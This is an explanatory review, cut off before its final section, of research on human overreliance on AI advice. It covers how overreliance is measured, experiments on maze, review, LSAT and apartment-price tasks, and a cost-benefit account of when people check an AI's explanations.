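# Explanation clarity, task difficulty and overreliance on AI advice

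## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Doctors reading scans and bank staff deciding on loans can now work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system that recommends an answer. The person looks at the case, sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Some systems also explain the recommendation, such as by highlighting the words in a text that most influenced it. The arrangement is meant to achieve complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This requires people to accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, while underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

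Experiments on whether explanations reduce overreliance have had mixed results, and many found no benefit. Explanations were expected to help because a person who can see the AI's reasons should notice when they are bad. Results may differ partly because some explanations are easier to understand and check than others, and some tasks are harder. Researchers study both factors mostly in online experiments. They randomly assign participants to see either the AI's answer alone (the prediction-only condition) or the same answer with an explanation, then compare how many wrong AI answers each group accepts.

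### The four outcomes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. In one of their experiments participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. Many of them answered 30 test questions, and the AI's suggestion was wrong on exactly six. An invented participant in such an experiment might produce these counts:

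| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (24 tasks) | 21: appropriate reliance | 3: underreliance |
| AI wrong (6 tasks) | 3: overreliance | 3: appropriate reliance |

Her overreliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%, which doesn't count the 24 tasks with right answers. Her underreliance is 3 out of 24, or 12.5%.

After rejecting a wrong answer, she still has to choose among three other exits. If she chooses correctly after two of her three justified rejections, she finishes with 23 right answers out of 30, or 77%. A participant who accepted every AI suggestion without looking at the maze would have got 24 right, the same as the AI alone, with an overreliance of 100%. Final accuracy is therefore a poor measure of overreliance. With only six wrong AI answers, accepting one more or one fewer moves her overreliance score by 17 percentage points, so only averages over many participants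 are informative.

Some researchers merge the two rows of the table into one score for appropriate reliance, which can hide how often people follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with and without written explanations, the explanations raised the merged score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, people followed the AI somewhat more often but were no better at catching its errors.

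### Guessing and coincidence

A person can agree with a wrong answer without having been influenced by it. The simplest way is to guess. With four options, a random guess lands on the AI's wrong answer 25% of the time, and with two options 50% of the time. This is the chance floor. An overreliance of 50% is thus twice the floor in the maze task, while in a yes-or-no task it is what participants would produce by tossing coins with the AI's answer hidden. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with more than two options for this reason. (The floor is a floor for guessers only. Someone who solves every maze has an overreliance of zero.)

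Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose people working alone get 30% of the relevant tasks wrong. If each task has two options, there is only one wrong answer, so all of those mistakes match the AI's and count as overreliance. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong answers, people would match the AI's mistake on only 10% of the tasks. Mistakes are seldom spread evenly, though. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that people may themselves find the AI's wrong answer convincing, in which case their agreement doesn't show that they followed the AI blindly.

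One way to separate influence from coincidence is to have a control group do the tasks without AI. For each task, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how much more often the advised group gives the AI's answer than the control group does, then divides that difference by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI, which is the share that advice could have moved. If 40% of unadvised people and 70% of advised people choose the AI's wrong answer, the advice moved 30 points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is 50%. The raw overreliance figure would have been 70%. The method works only on groups and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

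### A first answer before the advice

The other way is to ask each participant twice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then answer again. They set aside all cases in which the first answer already matched the AI's, because agreement there may be mere overlap. From the remaining cases they compute two ratios:

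- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended with the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

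Suppose the invented participant had answered each task before seeing the AI's advice. On the 24 tasks where the AI was right, her first answer was wrong 6 times, and she switched to the AI's answer in 3 of those, so her RAIR is 50%. On the 6 tasks where the AI was wrong, her first answer was right 4 times, and she kept it in 2 of those, so her RSR is also 50%. In the other two mazes, her first answer was wrong. In one she had picked the same exit as the AI, and in the other she picked a different wrong exit and stayed with it. Her overreliance score of 3 out of 6 therefore includes two cases in which she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and one in which the AI's advice matched a mistake she had already made.

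In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR barely moved, from 71.9% to 69.5%. The explanations therefore reduced underreliance but had no measurable effect on overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR in the group without explanations as a sign that people could tell wrong advice from right, but people in that group may simply have been reluctant to change their minds. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 28.1% of cases and a wrong answer for right advice in 29.6%. Because they switched at nearly the same rate whether the AI was right or wrong, the two ratios should be read together.

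Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that it is hard to conceive of reliance unless people form their own judgement. The two-step procedure ensures that they do by asking for a first answer. But outside the laboratory, a person may well accept the AI's answer to avoid the work of forming one. The experiment cannot observe that choice, because a participant who has already solved the maze has no work left to avoid.

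Most researchers now accept this drawback. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and found that 20 used a first answer or some other multi-step procedure. Those 20 include the maze experiments, in which participants saw the AI's suggestion together with the maze. Ten of the 22 scored whether people followed right answers and rejected wrong ones, ten used the logic of RAIR and RSR, and two measured whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not yet agreed on which measures to use.

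Papers also differ in how they calculate overreliance. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of initial disagreements. The invented participant initially disagreed with the AI 11 times and was misled twice, which gives 18%. Under Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition, the same behaviour gives 50%. Comparing percentages from different papers therefore requires checking their denominators. From here on, overreliance always means the share of wrong AI answers that people accept.

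### AI accuracy, participants and pay

Many experimenters choose the AI's error rate deliberately. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' pilot tests, people solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so the researchers set the simulated AI to be right on exactly 80%. If the AI were far more accurate than the participants, their best policy would be to accept all its answers, and an explanation that merely inspired trust would improve their accuracy just as one they understood would. If it were far less accurate, they could ignore it. When the two are about equally accurate, participants benefit from the AI only if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even if the averages match, accuracy can still differ at each level of difficulty. The easy mazes were ones that every pre-tester had solved, so the AI was clearly less accurate than people on those.

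Participants usually come from platforms such as Prolific, where people take part in studies for money. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them quickly (the mean in Raees and Papangelis's review is 309 per study), which helps when each person sees only a handful of wrong AI answers. Researchers can also screen participants, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did by admitting only native English speakers in the United States with at least 50 earlier submissions and an approval rating of 95% or more. However, most participants have no expertise in the task and lose little if they answer wrongly. The lack of expertise matters for medical or legal tasks, though not for mazes, and half of the reviewed studies acknowledge the problem.

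Pay matters because it determines what a participant gains by checking the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid $4 for about 20 minutes in most of their studies, with no bonus. A participant who accepts every suggestion without checking it gets the same $4 and finishes sooner. Flat pay is common in human-AI decision studies. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), an analysis of how such studies pay participants, found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned only base pay and the other 47 mentioned base pay with a bonus.

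A bonus for right answers gives people some reason to check the AI's advice, though often a weak one. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) observes that the usual bonus rewards final accuracy whether people solved the task themselves or copied the AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents per right answer on top of €5.83. At that rate, someone who always copies an AI that is right 80% of the time earns an average of 9.6 cents per task, and flawless checking would add 2.4 cents. Participants who decline to spend a minute on a hard maze for 2.4 cents are hardly being irrational. It is an open question how far such results apply to doctors or judges, for whom errors have much more serious consequences.

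### Judging the outcome or the strategy

If accepting AI advice without checking it can be sensible, then counting every accepted error as a failure seems too harsh. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two standards that researchers often conflate. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person goes with whichever could be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's, given what was known at the time.

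They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible. In the one case in 100,000 when the AI is wrong, accepting its answer counts as overreliance under the outcome standard but not under the strategy standard. In their other example, the AI makes the same favourable recommendation for two loan applications with identical details, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the loan officer should have accepted one recommendation and rejected the other, despite having no way to tell them apart.

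Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard. It is harder to apply, because the expected accuracy of each party depends on what information one assumes the person had: the AI's general record, the features of the case, or an explanation as well. Guo and colleagues offer a formal version. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

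γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

Under this definition, a person overrelies when γ is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. The analysis then separates the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom from the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions.

The invented participant shows why this division is useful. She followed the AI in 5 of her 11 disagreements with it. The AI was right in 6 of them, so someone who judged every case perfectly would have followed it at least 6 times and finished with 28 right answers out of 30. If she had followed it 5 times but chosen the best cases, she would have had 27 right answers instead of 23. She therefore lost one answer by following the AI too seldom and four by following it in the wrong cases. By Guo and colleagues' definition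 she slightly underrelies, and by the outcome measure she accepts half of the AI's errors. Both descriptions are correct, but her main problem is choosing when to follow the AI, and telling her to trust it less would not address that.

The outcome measure is still useful for comparing explanations. If randomly assigned groups get the same wrong answers and one group accepts fewer of them, the difference is a real effect of the explanations they saw, even if each acceptance was defensible. Overreliance has to be considered alongside underreliance, because an explanation that made people suspicious of all advice would also lower overreliance.

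### Difficulty and clarity

The experiments differ in what makes a task hard. Effort difficulty means the answer takes a long time to find but is clear once found, as in a large maze. Ambiguity difficulty means several answers look plausible no matter how long a person looks, as when a loan officer judges whether a borrower will repay. Explanation clarity is how little effort a person needs to understand an explanation. An explanation can be clear without revealing that the AI's answer is wrong.

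The kind of difficulty a task poses affects the measurement of overreliance. On ambiguous tasks, people and the AI are more likely to choose the same wrong answer independently, so raw overreliance can rise even when the AI's influence doesn't change. Experiments with these tasks most need a no-AI baseline or an answer that participants give before seeing the AI's. On tasks that are merely laborious, requiring a first answer makes participants do the work that the AI's suggestion would have let them skip.

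## Earlier experiments in which explanations did not reduce overreliance

Two studies published in 2021, before the maze experiments, gave researchers good reason to doubt that explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In one, people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions, and in the other, they estimated apartment prices. Both studies recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform similar to Prolific.

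### Product reviews and law-school questions

Several earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people in the United States, with about 100 in each condition.

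Some participants read 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 (84%), while people in pilot tests got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. Other participants answered 20 four-option questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The AI was right on 65% of the questions, and people in the pilot on 67%. A review took about 17 seconds and an LSAT question about a minute.

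Participants were paid for accuracy, which gave them more reason to check the AI than a flat fee would. On the reviews, they earned $0.50 for taking part, 5 cents for each right answer, and $0.25 for a closing survey. Anyone who scored above 90% got an extra $0.50, or $1.00 above 95%. Someone who always copied the AI would earn $2.10 from right answers and no bonus, compared with $3.50 for a perfect score. The LSAT participants earned 30 cents per right answer, with extra payments at 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, so copying the AI was enough to reach the middle payment. On the reviews, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which let them notice how often the AI failed.

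One group worked alone. All the others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, a percentage that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Some of these groups also saw an explanation, in one of three forms:

- an explanation of the AI's answer only, such as highlights on the words that most favoured "positive";
- explanations of the AI's two most likely answers, so that a review might have some words highlighted for "positive" and others for "negative";
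- an adaptive version, which explained only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and both answers when it was low.

Software picked the highlighted words in the reviews, except in an additional condition with the adaptive version, where one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each side. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so people wrote all of those. One researcher took the explanation of the right answer from a test-preparation book, cut it to at most two sentences, and wrote supporting arguments for the other options in the same tone and at similar length. So when the AI was wrong, participants read a competent human argument for a wrong answer.

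### Why confidence was the comparison

Unlike a group that sees only the AI's answers, a group that also sees its confidence has something to help it decide which answers to check. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so it was wrong on 28% of the less confident half and 4% of the other half. A participant could catch most of the errors without any explanation by reading the less confident half carefully.

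Of the 90 participants who mentioned confidence when describing how they had used the AI, 27% had a cut-off below which they tended to distrust it, usually somewhere between 80% and 100%. To be worth the time it takes to read, an explanation should tell people something that a confidence score doesn't. But a confidence score is a demanding baseline, and comparing explanations with it leaves open whether they would have helped more than the AI's answer alone.

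Explanations did not improve accuracy beyond showing people the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the answer and confidence reached 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. People who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for the book reviews and the LSAT questions were similar. In every condition with AI help, people were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations did not measurably increase this gain. Explanations that used phrases chosen by a person did not lead to significantly better decisions than those that used phrases highlighted by software.

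On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which can't be seen from total accuracy. The reviews had only two possible labels, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means higher overreliance. On the LSAT, some people may instead have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong option. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Their significance tests cover total accuracy, so the evidence for these opposite effects is weaker than the evidence that explanations failed to raise accuracy overall.

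The two effects can easily cancel out. Suppose an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 2 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 10. Over 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a participant would on average gain 0.84 correct decisions and lose 0.80. Accuracy would hardly change, but overreliance would rise by 10 points.

The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answers improved participants' accuracy on its errors by 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that people working alone seldom made, so participants could recognize them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught people to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for the beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One person stopped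 following the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers. This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

On the LSAT, 63% of participants who saw the adaptive, human-written explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Apartment prices and visible models

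Bansal and colleagues compared giving people explanations with giving them none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked more directly whether people make better use of a model that is easier to understand, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a statistical model's predictions.

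The researchers varied two things. The model used either two features of the apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, which included the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. And participants either saw how the model computed its price or saw only the price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature model was a short sum:

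price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's prices do not depend on the number of bedrooms, which leads to absurd results for odd layouts. The researchers invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000. They also used a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, which the model priced at $1,190,000, or $541,000 too high.

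In the first experiment, 1,250 people each received a flat $2.50. After ten practice apartments with the true prices shown, participants who had a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

Seeing the model's workings helped people predict its output when the model used two features, but not when it used eight. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output most accurately. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, even compared with people who saw no workings.

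On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula gave prices no closer to the model's than people who had an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because its prices were on average more accurate than their own.

When the model greatly overpriced the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see its workings gave estimates closer to its price than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' distance from the model's price did not differ significantly, but people who had seen the workings estimated the true price less accurately.

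The simple formula was the easiest to understand, but understanding it improved neither decision. People could have caught the error from the formula, because it included bathrooms and left out bedrooms. But they still had to notice that one bedroom and three bathrooms was a strange combination and consider how it would affect the formula's prediction. Showing two features instead of eight did not significantly change how far people moved from the inflated price.

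These results concern estimates on a sliding scale, so they don't measure how often people accepted wrong answers. They are consistent with overreliance, because people whose estimates stay closer to a badly wrong price are relying on it more. A selling price is also hard to verify. Someone who understands the formula perfectly can work out how the model got its number but can't check what the apartment sold for.

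### Looking for the cause

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not expected visibility to make people worse at catching errors, and they ran three more experiments to find out why. Their results on large mistakes were as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original procedure | Less correction of the three-bathroom price |
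| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction of the three-bathroom price |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first, before learning of the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half of participants got a warning about odd layouts | Less correction without the warning, no significant effect with it |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York's high prices had merely confused people from elsewhere. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. The researchers could then compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly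 between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. The researchers told a separate group that the predictions came from a human expert, and this made no significant difference either.

When people made their own estimates first, those who could see the model's workings corrected its large errors about as well as those who could not. One possible reason is that they had looked closely at each apartment before the formula could distract them. The difference in the first two experiments may also have come from what was on the screen, because people there gave their final estimates with their guess of the model's output still in view. Those who understood the formula had guessed its output correctly, so the price they had written down was much too high. Those with hidden models tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

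The fourth experiment separated these two possibilities by removing the guess. People who saw the workings still corrected the errors less, so the guess cannot have been the whole cause. Half of the participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, the difference between visible and hidden workings disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet and was no longer significant for a 350-square-foot apartment with the same rooms.

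The researchers took this as a sign of information overload, in which the coefficients took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not measure attention directly, and a message that names the problem could bring both groups to the same level whatever had caused the difference between them.

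### Anchoring

Researchers have proposed three broader psychological causes for results like these, and making an explanation easier to understand would be expected to have different effects depending on the cause. One is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust it too little. In the first apartment experiment, all four groups with a model gave higher prices for the odd apartments than the group without one. For the two-bathroom apartment, whose true price was known, the group without a model was the most accurate.

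Bansal and colleagues suspected that anchoring affected their participants too. On the reviews, participants saw the AI's recommendation before they had formed a view, and the highlights were drawn on the text, which made it almost impossible to judge a review independently. On the LSAT, all the AI's information was in a separate panel, and more participants reported using it to check an answer they had already reached.

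If anchoring is the main cause, a clearer explanation should do little to reduce overreliance, because people still see the AI's answer first. It could even increase overreliance by giving them a reason to stay near that answer. A more promising remedy is to have people answer before they see the advice, as in the third apartment experiment.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

A second account is that people trust an AI more simply because it gives reasons, whatever the reasons are. It draws on research into "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request ended with the empty reason "because I have to make copies" than when it gave no reason. The empty reason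 stopped working when the favour was larger because the person had many pages to copy. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried empty explanations in a small study of a nutrition app, and participants reported similar levels of trust to those for real explanations. Reported trust is weaker evidence than behaviour, however, since people may say they trust a system and still reject its advice.

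In the first experiment of the apartment study, people who saw the simple formula were slightly more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

Clearer explanations should increase overreliance if people take clarity as evidence that a system is capable, but should make no difference if the mere presence of an explanation creates trust. Studies of advice give some support to the first, more worrying possibility. *Right, No Matter Why*, a 2023 paper on AI fact-checking of health questions, cites earlier research in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

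Explanations don't always raise trust, though. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations of an agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Shorter explanations of why the agent did one thing rather than another produced more trust than the full ones. These results are compatible with the idea that clearer explanations increase trust, which is a problem when the system is wrong, though welcome when it is right.

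### Failure to engage

The remaining account is that people don't think about the explanation at all. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Checking an AI's reasons requires the slow kind, which most people avoid when they can. The written comments that Bansal and colleagues collected fit this account. Among review participants who mentioned using the explanations, about 30% used them to read faster and only 17% to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT, the share who checked was 2%, possibly because checking an argument about a logic question is much more work than checking a highlighted phrase. These figures rely on people's own descriptions, and someone might check without mentioning it.

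Under this account, the effect of clarity depends on why people fail to engage. If they accept the AI's answer out of habit, they will ignore an easy explanation as readily as a difficult one, and only a design that makes them think first (cognitive forcing) is likely to help. If they skip the explanation because reading it is too much work for what they stand to gain, an easier one should lead more of them to check, and overreliance should fall. Vasconcelos and colleagues took the second view, arguing that the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

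Neither of the 2021 studies could test that argument properly. Bansal and colleagues did not measure how much effort each explanation took to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that one model was easier to understand than another, but understanding it saved people little work because they still had to estimate the apartment's value themselves.

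## The cost-benefit account of overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong AI answers are making a choice, even if they don't notice it. They point out that people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, and that people override a virtual assistant when it misunderstands them. If people accepted machine suggestions by default, they would send the suggested reply and leave the assistant's mistake uncorrected.

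A person who receives AI advice can ignore it and do the task herself, check the AI's answer (using the explanation if there is one), or accept the answer without checking it. Doing the task and checking the answer both take time and concentration. Accepting the answer takes almost none, but she then adopts any mistakes in it. According to the cost-benefit account, she weighs the time and concentration each option takes against its likely benefits, such as money or professional success, and chooses the option with the highest subjective utility, which is economists' term for how much it is worth to her.

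The weighing need not be deliberate. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, calls it "an unconscious strategic choice". Asking people whether they weighed anything would therefore prove little. A better test is to change the costs or rewards and see whether behaviour changes.

### Research on mental effort

The idea that people trade accuracy against effort is much older than AI advice. Johnson and Payne explored it with computer simulations in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1985). Someone looking for an apartment can compare every apartment on every feature, or just take the cheapest. The thorough method should usually lead to a better choice, but the quick one takes much less work and may be sensible when little is at stake.

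Later experiments measured how strongly people avoid mental work. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found that people generally chose the less demanding of two tasks, and *Dispositional individual differences in cognitive effort investment* notes that money weakened this tendency. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose between two options that differed in how often they had to switch between two kinds of judgment about numbers. They picked the less demanding option 65% of the time. They were 95% accurate on that option and 93% accurate on the other, so fear of failing probably explains little of the preference. People with higher IQ scores avoided the demanding option slightly more, which suggests that people don't avoid effort only because they find the work too hard.

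Kool and Botvinick (2014), in *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control*, tested whether people treat mental work as they treat paid labour. Participants divided 40 minutes between two tasks that used the same photographs of faces. In the demanding task, they had to spot any face that matched the one three steps earlier, and they earned a little candy for every trial. In the easy task, they pressed a button whenever they saw a child, with a tone to alert them, and earned nothing. At a second session, the researchers halved the wage but gave each person just enough candy at the start to keep their total the same if they divided their time as before. Anyone who cared only about the total therefore had no reason to change, but participants spent 29% more time on the easy task and ended with 6% less candy. Economic theory predicts this shift when an hour of work pays less, though the analysis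 covered only 18 people.

*Mental labour* (Kool and Botvinick, 2018) reviews this line of research, and Vasconcelos and colleagues took their framework from it. Psychologists still disagree about why mental effort feels unpleasant, and Otto et al. (2026) compare several competing explanations. The account of overreliance doesn't depend on which explanation is right, as long as people act as if they weigh effort against its benefits.

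Researchers had already applied the idea to computers that help people decide. Designers of these systems used to assume that people with more computing power would analyse their problems in more depth. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, reported that experiments had not supported this assumption. When an aid made one way of deciding easier, people tended to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues took this finding from Todd and Benbasat's later work and adapted it into the general principle that if an explanation makes one strategy easier or more rewarding relative to the others, more people will use that strategy. *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice* adds that saving effort is not enough to change how people decide, and that the quality of the resulting decisions must also be considered.

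### The five predictions

Vasconcelos and colleagues derive five predictions from the framework:

1. As tasks get harder, explanations reduce overreliance more, compared with showing the AI's answer alone.
2. As an explanation takes less effort to understand, overreliance falls.
3. As the payment for a right answer rises, overreliance falls.
4. As tasks get harder, people place a higher value on the AI's explanation.
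5. As an explanation takes less effort to understand, people place a higher value on the AI.

The cost-benefit account's predictions about value help distinguish it from simpler accounts. A clear explanation might reduce overreliance merely by making the AI's mistake easy to notice. But if people will also give up some pay to have the clear explanation, they apparently recognize that it saves them work.

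In their reasoning for the second prediction, Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people can more easily tell whether an explanation is correct when it is easier to parse. This holds for their mazes, because they drew every wrong path through a wall, but it may not hold for other explanations.

### An illustration of when checking pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues give no equation for the choice, but a simple one can illustrate it. Suppose a participant earns a bonus *b* for each right answer. The AI is right with probability *p*, and she is right with probability *q* if she checks its answer first. Checking costs her *c*, her time and effort expressed in money. Accepting earns her *bp* on average and checking earns *bq* − *c*, so checking pays when

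b(q − p) > c

Suppose a participant earns 10 cents for each correct answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she is right 95% of the time after checking its advice. Checking then earns her an average of 10 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5 cents more per task. If she values her time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.5 seconds.

Suppose that checking takes 30 seconds without an explanation. That time costs her 10 cents, as much as the whole bonus, so she does better to accept. An explanation that cuts the check to 4 seconds lowers the cost to 1.3 cents, which makes checking slightly better than accepting. An explanation that cuts it to 15 seconds halves the work, but checking still costs 5 cents, so she still does better to accept. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the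 theory is that people engage with explanations that are simpler than the task itself. In this example, a simpler explanation is not enough, because checking also has to be worth more than accepting, which takes almost no effort.

The AI's accuracy matters just as much. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the participant were still right only 95% of the time after checking, checking would make her less accurate, even if it took no time. Even a perfect check would gain her only 0.1 cents, which is worth 0.3 seconds of her time. No realistic explanation is that quick to check, so she would accept the AI's rare mistakes. A larger bonus makes checking more worthwhile. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the 30-second check is worth doing once the bonus exceeds 67 cents.

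*When Thinking Pays Off* derives a similar rule for a choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task alone, with a penalty for wrong answers. A rational person accepts when

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Without a penalty, this is the break-even rule above, except that the person decides whether to solve the task herself rather than whether to check the advice. It implies that even a perfectly informed person will sometimes take advice from an AI that is less accurate than she is, because the gain in accuracy from solving the task herself is not worth the effort.

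To reduce overreliance, the paper proposes paying people extra for solving tasks themselves. In an experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. With ordinary pay, they accepted the AI's answer without attempting the task in 50.5% of cases. A bonus for every correct independent answer cut this to 13.0%, and a bonus offered only where the AI's confidence was low cut it to 19.9%. Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often on images where the AI was better than people. When every image carried a bonus, many participants chose to solve the task and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some of them may have agreed with it, but others wrote that they did this for the money, so the bonus did not always make people look harder for errors.

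### Why difficulty works in both directions

On this account, people who see only the AI's answer overrely more on harder tasks, and a clear explanation can reduce overreliance more on those tasks. With only the answer, people have to solve the maze themselves to check it, so checking takes more effort in a larger maze. The table continues the illustration with invented checking times for a small and a large maze. It shows the net gain, in cents, from checking one answer if checking always brings the participant to 95% accuracy.

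| | AI's answer only | Directions in words | Path drawn on the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 3 seconds: +0.5 | 3 seconds: +0.5 | 2 seconds: +0.8 |
| Large maze | 30 seconds: −8.5 | 30 seconds: −8.5 | 4 seconds: +0.2 |

In the small maze she checks the AI's answer with or without an explanation, so overreliance is low and an explanation can't reduce it much. In the large maze she accepts an answer that comes without an explanation. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") don't help, because following them through the maze takes as long as solving it. Only the drawn path makes checking worthwhile and so reduces overreliance.

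However, the advantage of a clear explanation may not keep growing as the task gets harder. A longer path takes longer to trace, and if tracing it took 6 seconds, the participant would go back to accepting the AI's advice without checking it. The first prediction therefore depends on the explanation staying quick to check as difficulty increases.

The formula is also too simple, because it predicts that everyone with the same costs and rewards will do the same thing. People differ in how much they value their time and dislike concentrating, so the share who check should rise gradually as checking gets easier. People also have rewards other than money. Most of the maze participants received flat pay with no bonus, so the formula gave them no reason to check, but they still rejected many of the AI's wrong answers. Some told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht,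 Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that effort can add value as well as put people off. Nobody measured these other rewards in the maze studies, so the account can predict whether overreliance will rise or fall when conditions change, but not how high it will be.

### Rereading the earlier results

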